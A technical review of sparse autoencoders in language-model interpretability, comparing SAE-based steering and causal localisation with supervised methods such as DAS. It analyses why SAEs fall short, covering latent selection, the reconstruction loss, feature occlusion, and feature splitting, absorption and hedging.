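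Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Guo and colleagues ranked latents with a statistical measure of importance and then set them to zero one at a time. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their results, but the overall comparison supports it. Across four language models, the gradient correctly predicted whether removing a latent would have a positive or negative effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for a linear probe. The probe's figures look worse than random guessing partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong, and many latents were never active at the one token the probe read.

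The difference also affects which latents one would choose. Guo and colleagues compared candidate latents in 28 groups, steering each latent by its highest observed value. The gradient identified the latent with the largest effect in 16 groups, the importance measure in three and the probe's weight in one. At five times that amount, the gradient's predictions also failed for most latents, so the gradient is a good guide only to moderate edits.

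### Latents that change the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it used poorly chosen latents. They distinguish latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that make the model write about it. They pass each latent's decoder direction through the model's output layer to get token scores, and list the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear on this list.

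For the output score, they amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". They then take the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If it has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens and probability p, the score is

(1 − r/V) p

minus the same quantity without the amplification.

A latent at layer 8 had an input score of 0.82, because it was active on words such as "primary", and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent for hair at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few latents scored high on both measures. In random samples from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, high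 input scores were typical in the first half of the network, and high output scores were typical in the last third.

Arad and colleagues then reran the steering test on the 9B model. The table compares their SAE scores with those from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
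| ReFT-r1, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |

With the filter, SAEs score above ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and reach 87 per cent of its score at layer 20. But 29 per cent of the improvement at layer 20 and 75 per cent at layer 31 came from the rerun, before any filtering. Arad and colleagues used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and drew their own sample of instructions, but copied the other methods' scores from the original paper. The same changes might have raised those scores too.

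The filter also drops concepts from the evaluation without looking for better latents for them. Suppose four of ten concepts score 0.8 and the other six score 0.1, for an average of 0.38. Dropping the six raises the average to 0.8 but does not help anyone steer towards them. The other methods had to steer towards every concept. Arad and colleagues therefore show that a test that takes little compute can usefully identify in advance which latents will steer well, but not that the dictionary has a good latent for each concept, as the first premise requires.

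Testing a latent on a single neutral phrase may also be too narrow. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many different contexts in Gemma-2 2B and measured how the model's token scores changed. For most latents, the changes had no consistent direction, so a latent that promotes the right word after one phrase may have a different effect after another.

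### Choosing latents from labelled text

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) looked for latents that match labels written by people. They used posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. For each pair of latent and tag, they predicted that a post had the tag if the latent was active on more than a threshold share of its tokens. They scored each pair by how precise and how complete these predictions were, correcting for the rarity of some tags. After discarding tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best pairs.

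On Gemma-2 9B, SAE steering using tags from several forums scored close to LoRA's results in AxBench. This held at layer 32 and at layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to develop the method. SAE steering still scored below prompting. The concepts differ from those in AxBench, and prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's, possibly because plain tags such as "baseball" are easier for a model to follow than Neuronpedia's descriptions.

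The tuning also differs. Jørgensen and Hansen fixed each latent at one of 20 values, chosen by repeated cross-validation on 20 instructions. They present choosing a separate strength for each latent as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues describe doing the same for each concept, so tuning the strength separately cannot by itself explain the higher scores.

Removing the output score from the procedure made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with the importance Arad and colleagues give it. The result also contrasts with AxBench, where choosing latents by association improved detection but not steering. A likely reason is that Wu and colleagues fixed the concept first and then looked for a latent, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen also searched over concepts and kept only the best matches, which favours concepts that the dictionary covers well. A control experiment suggests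 that the choice of latents also helped, because latents from the procedure steered better than random ones even when Neuronpedia's descriptions were the targets for both.

Steering can also use many latents at once. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) chose sets of latents from labelled positive and negative examples and steered with the sum of their directions. When the goal was to make Llama2-7B's responses less toxic, sets chosen in four different ways succeeded 72 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for difference-in-means on the full activations and 71 per cent for a linear probe. On Gemma-2 2B, the sets did slightly better than both on this task, but slightly worse than difference-in-means on a task about conflicting knowledge.

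Replacing some of the 100 chosen latents with random lower-ranked ones sometimes improved the result. This is weak evidence for Liu and colleagues' claim that ranking latents by statistics misses better combinations, because they drew 32 random sets and some would do better by chance. The results of their own method, which adds latents whose decoder directions are similar to those of the latents already chosen, are more convincing. It raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, although the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points.

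Poor latent selection therefore seems to explain much of why SAEs underperform difference-in-means. For concepts that a dictionary covers well, it may also explain most of why they underperform LoRA. None of these studies shows that better selection would help as much with a concept fixed in advance, and SAE steering has not matched prompting on AxBench.

### Selection by counterfactual labels

In localisation, the same explanation could partly account for the SAE's low score in *RAVEL*, where a classifier chose latents by association. But in *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues chose latents by the effect of swapping them. The second premise is therefore false in *MIB*, and on this explanation the gap should disappear.

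DAS also outperforms masked SAE latents on ARC (Easy), a set of school science questions in the benchmark. For the position of the correct answer, DAS reaches 88 per cent at its best layer in Gemma-2 and 84 per cent in Llama-3.1. Masked SAE latents reach 70 and 67 per cent, and masked neurons reach 80 and 82 per cent.

A defender of SAEs could reply that a good set of latents exists and that mask training fails to find it. The formula for the mask makes this plausible. Differentiating the blended value of latent i with respect to its mask parameter gives

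∂fᵢ/∂mᵢ = (1/T) σ(1 − σ) (fᵢ(s) − fᵢ(b))

where σ stands for σ(mᵢ/T). If the latent is silent on both inputs, the derivative is zero and the pair provides no information about whether to swap it. Suppose a latent is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently for the base and the counterfactual. It would then be active in only about two of the 110 training pairs in the benchmark's simplest multiple-choice task, while most neurons would differ on nearly every pair. The falling temperature makes early mistakes hard to correct. At mᵢ = 0.1, the factor σ(1 − σ)/T drops from 0.25 to 0.0045 as T falls from 1 to 0.01.

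Learned masks can also include many latents that are rarely active. Hoang and colleagues used a learned mask to find the latents for a city's country in three SAEs for Gemma-2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. The procedure is meant to find the smallest sufficient set, but it selected 12,900, 2,828 and 3,654 latents in the three SAEs. Between 40 and 59 per cent of the selected latents were active in fewer than eight of the contexts examined. Such latents could remain in the mask simply because they were active too rarely for training to remove them. They do little harm, since swapping an inactive latent changes nothing. The mask is therefore poor evidence about which latents matter, but it can still produce accurate swaps.

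If scarce training data were the main obstacle, SAEs should do relatively well on tasks with plenty of data. They do on the continent variable in Gemma-2, where SAE latents beat neurons. Addition also has plenty of data, but for the carry in Llama-3.1, the best-layer accuracy is 55 per cent with SAE latents, 58 with neurons and 65 with DAS. The number of units cannot be the whole obstacle either, since learned masks worked well over the roughly 350,000 units of the largest mixtures that Shafran and colleagues trained.

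The answer token provides a further test. Since a whole-vector swap late in the network is enough to change it, a mask could simply include every latent. Masked neurons reach 99 per cent on Gemma-2 and 100 per cent on Llama-3.1 for this variable on ARC (Easy), but masked SAE latents reach only 89 and 94. If the mask includes every latent, the intervention gives

b′ = s + e_b − e_s

where e_b and e_s are the reconstruction errors on the base and counterfactual inputs. The result is the counterfactual activation with the wrong error attached. Either training failed to find even this mask, or the error contains information that affects the answer. Swapping every latent without training a mask would distinguish the two possibilities, but it is not among the benchmark's five baselines.

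Choosing the wrong latents therefore explains less of the SAEs' shortfall in localisation than in steering. Imperfect mask training probably lowers SAE accuracy somewhat on small datasets, but in experiments so far, no set of latents has closed the remaining gap to DAS on the multiple-choice variables.

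## A reconstruction loss that ignores what the task depends on

If no choice of latents closes the gap to DAS on the multiple-choice variables, the dictionary may not contain suitable latents. This could be because the SAE is trained to reduce squared error, which depends on how large a component of the activation is and how often it appears, while the answer to a task may depend on a component that is small or rare. The SAE can omit such a component, or encode only part of it, with almost no effect on its training loss. The DAS loss depends on the model's answer, so a small component affects the loss as much as a large one if it changes the answer equally.

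### What a latent contributes to the loss

Suppose a feature adds a vector of length a to the activation on a fraction p of tokens, and nothing on the rest. The vector is perpendicular to everything else in the activation, and the loss includes a fixed penalty λ for each active latent. Without a latent for this feature, the reconstruction misses it whenever it appears, which adds pa² to the average loss. A latent that reproduces the feature exactly removes that error, but it is active on the same tokens and so adds pλ. Learning the feature therefore lowers the loss by

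p(a² − λ)

This expression does not include the feature's effect on the model's output. The table shows the expression's value for three invented features with λ = 0.4.

| Feature | Size a | Frequency p | Gain from learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 3 | 0.01 | 0.086 |
| Task variable | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.0048 |
| Weaker task variable | 0.6 | 0.02 | −0.0008 |

The formatting feature has 18 times the gain of the first task variable, although it occurs half as often. The gains would be the same even if the task variable completely determined the answer and formatting had no effect on it. If one latent is left, using it for formatting gives the lowest loss. The weaker task variable has a negative gain, so the dictionary with the lowest loss would omit it no matter how many latents were available.

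The standard SAE loss penalises the sum of the latents' values rather than their number. For a feature of size a, the best value f minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, every latent falls short by 0.2, so the formatting feature loses 7 per cent of its size and the task variable loses 25 per cent. The gain becomes p(a − λ/2)², which is 0.0784 for formatting and 0.0072 for the task variable, so formatting still has the larger gain. The weaker task variable is now worth learning, but its latent would encode only two-thirds of it.

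An SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents active on each token has no such penalty, but it drops a weak feature whenever enough stronger ones are present.

The derivation leaves out several things that matter in a real model. In superposition, features are not perpendicular, so one latent can reproduce part of another feature. Features that often appear together can share a latent and so incur one penalty instead of two. Training may also fail to find the best dictionary. The argument also assumes that the variables researchers look for are small or rare compared with the rest of the activation, which algebra cannot prove.

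### Supervised and sparse dictionaries on the same task

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, trained some SAEs on a task's own prompts and others on web text. Comparing them helps separate the effect of a variable's rarity from that of its size, because a variable that seldom matters in web text is present in every task prompt.

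Makelov and colleagues used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and which of the two comes first. Earlier research had traced the attention heads (parallel units within an attention block) that solve this task. They intervened on groups of these heads rather than on the residual stream.

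Their supervised dictionary is built from averages, without gradient descent. The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over prompts with that indirect object, minus the average over all prompts. To change Mary to Alice, they subtract Mary's vector from the activation and add Alice's. They count an edit as correct if the model then predicts the same next token as it does with the activation from a prompt whose indirect object is Alice. Unlike DAS, this method computes its vectors from labeled inputs and doesn't use the model's outputs.

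Each SAE edit removed one latent and added another. Makelov and colleagues chose the pair either by how well each latent's activity matched the name or by searching for the pair that brought the activation closest to the counterfactual one. Standard SAEs trained on the task data did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, and those trained on web text did worse still. Two newer designs trained on the task data were competitive with the supervised dictionary, especially when the pair was chosen by search. One, the gated SAE, computes whether a latent is active separately from its value, and the other keeps a fixed number of latents active.

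A strong version of the argument is therefore false, because an SAE trained with squared error can learn usable task variables if the training data contain little else. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The fixed-number SAE had three active latents per activation, one for each attribute, and the search used the counterfactual activation itself. Someone looking for an unknown variable in a general-purpose dictionary has neither advantage.

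Rarity would help explain the weaker results with web text, and it might also explain some of the variation between variables in *MIB*. General text often mentions cities and places, but lettered lists of options with one correct answer are probably much less common. SAE latents beat neurons on the continent variable in Gemma-2 but trailed them on the position of the correct answer. This explanation remains a conjecture, because nobody has measured how often these variables are active in the SAEs' training text, and SAE latents did not show the same advantage on the continent variable in Llama-3.1.

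### Feature occlusion

Size can matter even when two attributes are equally common. The query vector in one of the heads determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, and it contains both the indirect object and the subject. Removing either attribute changed the difference between the two names' log-probabilities by about 0.5, so the model relied on both about equally.

Makelov and colleagues then counted the names for which a task-trained SAE had a matching latent. They scored each match by F1, which combines the share of the latent's activations that occur on prompts with the name and the share of prompts with the name that activate the latent. The table gives the percentage of names with a latent scoring at least 0.5, for the smallest and largest dictionaries they trained.

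| Sparsity penalty | Indirect object, 1,024 latents | Indirect object, 8,192 latents | Subject, 1,024 latents | Subject, 8,192 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 81 | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 38 | 63 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion, where a stronger concept hides a weaker one in the same activation even though the model uses both. The supervised vectors for the indirect object were slightly longer than those for the subject. To test whether length was the cause, they subtracted a growing fraction of the indirect-object vectors from the activations. The more they subtracted, the more subject names the SAEs found. A toy model built from random vectors with the same lengths produced a similar pattern.

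This experiment is good evidence that size affects what an SAE learns, because it changed the size of one attribute and left the other alone. It also shows the limits of the formula. Suppose the two kinds of vector have lengths of 1.1 and 1, and the penalty is 0.4 per active latent. The gains then differ by a factor of only 1.35, and both kinds are worth learning. Only a penalty between 1 and 1.21 would make the longer vectors worth learning but not the shorter ones. Yet matching latents never covered more than 10 per cent of subjects, even though Makelov and colleagues varied the penalty a hundredfold.

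Weakening the penalty from 1.0 to 0.04 reduced the number of matches, although the formula implies that a weaker penalty makes more features worth learning. Perhaps a weak penalty lets several latents share each name, so none matches it well. In any case, something the formula excludes, such as overlap between the names' directions, must magnify a small difference in size. SAEs trained on the same queries also split the order of the two names across ten or more latents, a separate problem covered in the next section.

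### Frequent and rare features in synthetic data

Nobody knows the full list of true features in a language model, so we can't measure what share of them an SAE has found. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by generating synthetic activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, with sizes that varied around 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, enough for one per true feature, and a target of 20 active at a time.

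The measure of reconstruction was explained variance,

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

which is 0 if the SAE does no better than always outputting the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. A true feature's recovery score is its highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

In the more realistic setting, the most frequent features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

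An SAE can explain most of the variance without having a latent for most of the features, because some features are active much more often than others. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all activity, and the most frequent 43 per cent account for nearly 99 per cent. A causal variable that matters only in arithmetic or multiple-choice prompts could easily be one of the rarer features that the SAE misses.

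A second setting gave every feature the same frequency, so the formula assigns them all similar gains. The fixed-number SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, as the formula would suggest. But the other three designs recovered almost none while explaining about 67 per cent of the variance. One of them found only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. Rarity cannot explain these failures. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the features overlap heavily, and an SAE can apparently reconstruct their sums fairly well from quite different directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the fixed-number SAE's success to its strict limit on active latents for every input, which leaves less room for such alternatives.

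The synthetic features activated independently of one another, unlike those in a language model. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder, but they did not show this in the main experiment.

### Task information left in the reconstruction error

In *MIB*, any component that the SAE does not encode keeps its base value during a swap, because the intervention restores the base input's error. The difference between the counterfactual and base activations has two parts:

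s − b = (ŝ − b̂) + (e_s − e_b)

Swapping latents moves only the part of the activation that they reconstruct, while swapping the whole vector also moves the reconstruction error. Suppose that each possible position of the correct answer has its own direction of size 0.8, and that the latents capture 0.6 of that 0.8, as in the calculation with the standard penalty. The correct answer is the fourth option in the base and the second in the counterfactual. After the latents are swapped, the activation contains 0.6 of "second" from the new latents and 0.2 of "fourth" from the old error, so the model would probably still choose the second option. If the latents captured only 0.3, the activation would contain 0.3 of "second" and 0.5 of "fourth", and the swap would fail.

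In the benchmark's simplest multiple-choice task, masked SAE latents reach 65 per cent for the answer's position at the best layer of Gemma-2, while swapping the whole vector reaches 77 per cent. As with the answer token, the gap could be due to information left in the SAE's reconstruction error or to a failure to train the mask. One could test the first explanation by swapping only the error, b′ = b + e_s − e_b, and checking whether the answer moves towards the counterfactual position.

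The 12-point difference is also uncertain. With 50 questions for each method and separate samples, it would have a standard error of 9 points.

Makelov and colleagues measured the information in the error more directly. They replaced each activation in the indirect-object task with the average activation over all prompts plus the SAE's error on the current prompt, so only the error varied between prompts. Without intervention, the log-probabilities of the two names differed by about 3.3. If this difference fell to zero with the average alone but to 1.1 with the error added, the error would preserve a third of the model's performance on this measure.

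Standard SAEs trained on the task data did well on this test, so their errors contained little that the model needed. SAEs trained on web text did not, which indicates that their errors still carried information about the names. The general-purpose dictionaries in *MIB* are more like the SAEs trained on web text, although they come from larger models and cover the residual stream.

Research on the error in general has been less conclusive. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs trained on earlier components of a model can reduce the error of a later SAE, including the part that no linear function of the activation predicts, so at least some of the error is recoverable structure. An Alignment Forum post, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, considers whether the error contains logical combinations of simpler features, such as "A and not B", but linear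 probes trained on the error gave inconclusive results.

### Dictionaries with partly random directions

If reconstruction training finds the directions a task depends on, a trained SAE should edit the model much better than one with random directions. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted ones on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3 8B. The first had fixed random decoder directions, and its encoder learned when to use them. The second had fixed random encoder directions, so training could set only each latent's threshold and decoder direction. The third started with random decoder directions, and training could change each one only if its cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more.

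The causal editing evaluation used the *RAVEL* task and a trained mask over the latents. The table gives the scores on Gemma-2 2B for SAEs whose active latents are selected across a batch of inputs.

| Version of the SAE | Average of Cause and Isolation |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder free to move near its random start | up to 0.78 |
| Random fixed encoder | 0.63 |
| Random fixed decoder | 0.57–0.62 |

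Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The version whose decoder could move provides most of the support for this conclusion, because both fixed versions did clearly worse. The random decoder improved on the do-nothing score of about 0.5 by roughly a third to a half as much as the trained SAE did. Makelov and colleagues also found that freezing the decoder at its random start made edits much less accurate in the indirect-object task.

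A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point still allows a direction to turn 37 degrees. If it turns that far towards a target perpendicular to its start, its cosine similarity with the target reaches 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma-2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The third version can therefore learn a good deal about the activations, and calling its directions random would be misleading.

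Even so, the results matter for the comparison with DAS in two ways. First, a mask over 73,728 latents can produce some correct edits even if training never adjusted their directions, so a modest *RAVEL* score is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the variable. Second, better reconstruction did not bring better editing. The version that training could adjust only near its random start reconstructed activations less well than the trained SAE, with explained variance of 0.79 against 0.85 in one design, but its editing scores were as good or better. The trained SAE's extra explained variance evidently came from components that the *RAVEL* edits did not need, as the argument about squared error predicts. The highest score, 0.78, came from a single training run, so the apparent advantage over the trained SAE may be noise.

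### Preserving behaviour without separating variables

One objection to the whole argument is that SAE reconstructions preserve most of a model's behaviour. If the loss really omitted what tasks depend on, substituting the reconstructions should damage the model badly. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, put this reasoning into a precise form. They replace an activation with its reconstruction, using only latents from a pool seen on earlier text, and prove an upper limit on the original model's average loss. The limit is the sum of

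- the patched model's loss on held-out text
- the average change in loss caused by reconstruction
- the share of inputs that need a latent outside the pool, multiplied by the range of possible losses
- a margin for sampling error.

The limit is informative if the total is below the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained informative limits for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, the limits were tighter at later layers, where reconstructions were more accurate and the remaining layers amplified their errors less. The layer mattered much less in GPT-2 Small.

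This limit is a low bar, because uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, far worse than any working language model. It also applies to the average loss over ordinary text, which barely changes when a rare variable is lost. If one token in 10,000 depends on a variable, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 5 bits, the average loss rises by only 0.0005 bits. A dictionary could omit the variable and still preserve the model's behaviour almost perfectly by this measure.

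The objection also fails for a variable that the reconstruction preserves, because intervening on a variable requires separating it from others. In the earlier example of four cities, the activations were (2, 0) for Paris, (0, 2) for Lisbon, (0, −2) for Abidjan and (−2, 0) for Luanda. An SAE with one latent per city, each pointing in the direction of that city's activation, reconstructs all four activations exactly, so it loses no information.

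Suppose we try to move Paris to Africa while keeping its language French, with Luanda as the counterfactual. The intended result is Abidjan's activation, but no mask produces it. Swapping only the Paris latent turns it off and gives (0, 0), which determines neither the continent nor the language. Swapping only the Luanda latent adds (−2, 0) to (2, 0) and also gives (0, 0). Swapping both gives Luanda's activation, which changes the language to Portuguese. The Abidjan latent is inactive on both inputs, so swapping it changes nothing.

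Another SAE with four latents could have one each for Europe, Africa, French and Portuguese. It also reconstructs every city exactly, and swapping its two continent latents turns Paris into Abidjan as intended. But each city now activates two latents instead of one, so a penalty per active latent is 2λ instead of λ, and the standard penalty on latent values is 2.83λ instead of 2λ. The dictionary with one latent per city therefore has the lower loss, even though its latents cannot be used to change the continent alone. With thousands of cities, a small dictionary would run out of latents, and shared latents for continents would become worthwhile. But a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents has room for many individual cities.

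Experiments on language models also show that SAEs can preserve information without giving good control over it. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 Small still named the right person when it used reconstructions from standard task-trained SAEs, but editing the SAEs' latents worked poorly for changing the names. Chaudhary and Geiger found the same pattern with OpenAI's SAE in their study of cities.

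Makelov and colleagues found another case in a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Their prompts described a child who loved an animal and a sport, and ended with "really loved both". A supervised edit of the animal made the new animal the model's top choice among six in 73 per cent of cases, close to the 77 per cent from copying in the real counterfactual activation. The SAEs for this model kept 32 or 64 latents per token and explained a good share of the variance on the model's own training text, but changing two to eight of their latents did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised edit.

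## Splitting and absorption of related concepts

In the four-city example, the sparsity penalty favoured a dictionary with one latent per city over one with separate latents for continents and languages. The penalty also affects hierarchical concepts, such as "in Europe" and "in France", where the second always implies the first. Researchers have described three distortions among related concepts.

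Feature splitting replaces one latent with several narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an SAE for Gemma-2 2B with separate latents for tokens beginning with capital L and lower-case l. The paper also introduced the term feature absorption for cases where a general latent fails to activate on some inputs where it should, and a more specific latent contributes the general direction instead. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a distortion in narrow dictionaries. When a dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, a single latent mixes the directions of both.

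| Distortion | Example | Condition | More severe in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | "Western Europe" and "Eastern Europe" replace "Europe" | A concept has narrower kinds | Wider and sparser dictionaries |
| Absorption | "Europe" is silent for Paris, and "France" writes both directions | One concept implies another | Wider and sparser dictionaries |
| Hedging | "Europe" also writes a little of the France direction | Two concepts are correlated and one has no latent | Narrower dictionaries |

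### Why the Europe latent is silent for Paris

Suppose a model adds a vector u to the activation for every European city, and also adds a vector v if the city is French. The two vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Ignoring everything else about the cities, the activation is u for Rome and u + v for Paris.

The obvious dictionary has a Europe latent that reads and writes u, and a France latent that reads and writes v. Both have the value 1 on Paris, so the sum that the sparsity penalty multiplies is 2. Changing two of the vectors lowers this sum to 1 while still reconstructing both Paris and Rome exactly. The Europe latent now reads along u − v instead of u, and the France latent writes u + v instead of v. On Rome, the Europe latent has the value 1 and the France latent 0, so the output is u. On Paris, the Europe latent's reading is (u − v)·(u + v) = 0 and the France latent has the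 value 1, so the output is u + v.

Chanin and colleagues prove that every step towards this arrangement lowers the loss. Let the Europe latent read along u − δv and the France latent write v + δu, where δ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the average sum of the two latents is

p_F (2 − δ) + p_E

where p_F is the share of tokens that name French cities and p_E the share that name other European cities. If these shares are 0.005 and 0.015, full absorption lowers the sum from 0.025 to 0.020. The reconstruction term does not counteract this, because it is zero throughout.

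The proof allows the France latent's decoder vector to have length √2. Many SAEs keep all decoder vectors at length 1, so the France latent would need the value √2 on Paris. Absorption would still reduce the sparsity penalty, but by 0.59 instead of 1. In an SAE that limits the number of active latents, absorption frees one latent to represent something else.

Small trained SAEs behave as the proof predicts. With four independent, perpendicular features, an SAE with four latents learned one latent for each. When one feature could appear only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed arrangement. Less regular data made the absorption partial. When the general feature varied in size, its latent typically had a value of about 0.2 if the specific feature was also present, compared with 1 if the general feature appeared alone. When the specific feature appeared without the general one 5 per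 cent of the time, the general latent had a value of 0.67 if both were present.

### The effect on a swap

Suppose we want to change Paris's continent to Asia while keeping its country, using Tokyo as the counterfactual. The dictionary has absorbed Europe into its France latent, but it has separate latents for Asia and Japan. The table shows the directions in the activation after each swap.

| Latents swapped | Activation afterwards | Continent | Country |
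|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Europe + France | Europe | France |
| Europe, Asia | Europe + Asia + France | Undecided | France |
| Europe, Asia, France | Asia | Asia | None |
| Europe, Asia, France, Japan | Asia + Japan | Asia | Japan |

Without absorption, the second row would give Asia + France, as intended. With absorption, the first two swaps preserve the country but do not change the continent cleanly, so they do well on Isolation and badly on Cause. The last two change the continent but lose the country, so their results are reversed. DAS could still succeed on the same activations, because the model keeps the two attributes separate even though the dictionary does not. Swapping the subspace spanned by the Europe and Asia directions gives Asia + France.

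Absorption can also make the reverse swap fail. If Tokyo is the base and Paris the counterfactual, swapping the Europe and Asia latents removes Asia but adds nothing. A swap therefore fails if absorption affects either city. If absorption affects a share *a* of cities, and the experimenter draws the two cities independently, the share of swaps that fail is 1 − (1 − *a*)². To illustrate absorption, *SAEBench* describes a latent that misses 5 per cent of the tokens it should detect. At that rate, nearly 10 per cent of swaps would fail.

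SAE latents scored 18 points lower than DAS for the position of the correct answer in Gemma-2. If full absorption were the only cause, it would have to affect about 9 per cent of inputs, which is not an extreme rate. Partial absorption does less damage. If the Europe latent is 0.2 on Paris, swapping the Europe and Asia latents leaves 0.8 of Europe alongside a full unit of Asia, and the model might well answer Asia.

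### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in spelling, where the correct answer is known for every token. They gave Gemma-2 2B solved examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activation at that word and compared it with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. The SAEs came from GemmaScope and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. No SAE classified first letters as well as the probes. The latents of sparser SAEs gave few false positives but missed many tokens, and those of denser SAEs did the reverse.

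At layer 3, one latent detected tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" activated instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Setting this latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. After Chanin and colleagues subtracted the probe's direction from the latent's decoder vector, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the model was relying on the S component that the "short" latent added.

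To measure how common this is, they took the tokens that a probe classified correctly and counted those on which

- every latent that normally tracks the letter was silent
- some other latent had a much larger effect on the answer than any of the rest
- that latent's direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate rose with SAE width and sparsity. Absorption occurred in every SAE the researchers tested, including some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the general direction. It cannot be measured beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2 2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to another token. The experiments removed latents rather than swapping them, so they show that absorption changes a latent's effect on the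 output but do not give interchange scores.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Making a dictionary narrower reduces absorption but increases hedging. Suppose the dictionary has a single latent, 25 per cent of inputs mention Europe, and 20 per cent of those also mention France. The latent reads and writes one direction of length 1, at an angle θ from the Europe direction towards the France direction. Its average squared error is

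0.3 − (0.25 cos²θ + 0.05 sin²θ + 0.1 sinθ cosθ)

At θ = 0, the latent represents only Europe and the error is 0.05. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when θ is 13.3 degrees and the latent's France component is 0.24 times its Europe component. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained a single-latent SAE on features with these frequencies and found a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this mixing, because France never appears without Europe, so adding a France component never makes the latent active on more inputs. For correlated features where neither implies the other, a strong enough penalty did prevent hedging.

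Turning this latent off for Paris removes the Europe component but also 28 per cent of the France component. The model would probably still place Paris in France, so one hedged feature should lower Isolation only slightly. But a latent in a real SAE may mix in components of many correlated features, and their combined effect could be larger.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the added latents. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now have their own latents, their decoder directions should shift along those of the new latents. On Gemma-2 2B, the shift was greater than chance at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much larger at 4,096 and below. In a separate test, a single added latent detected links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that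 lost most of its component along the new latent's direction detected an HTML attribute used for such links.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs perform worse than supervised methods. They showed that hedging is widespread but did not test how much it affects intervention results. Hedging was weakest in the widest SAEs, and GemmaScope's dictionaries are wide enough that absorption seems the more likely problem in *MIB*.

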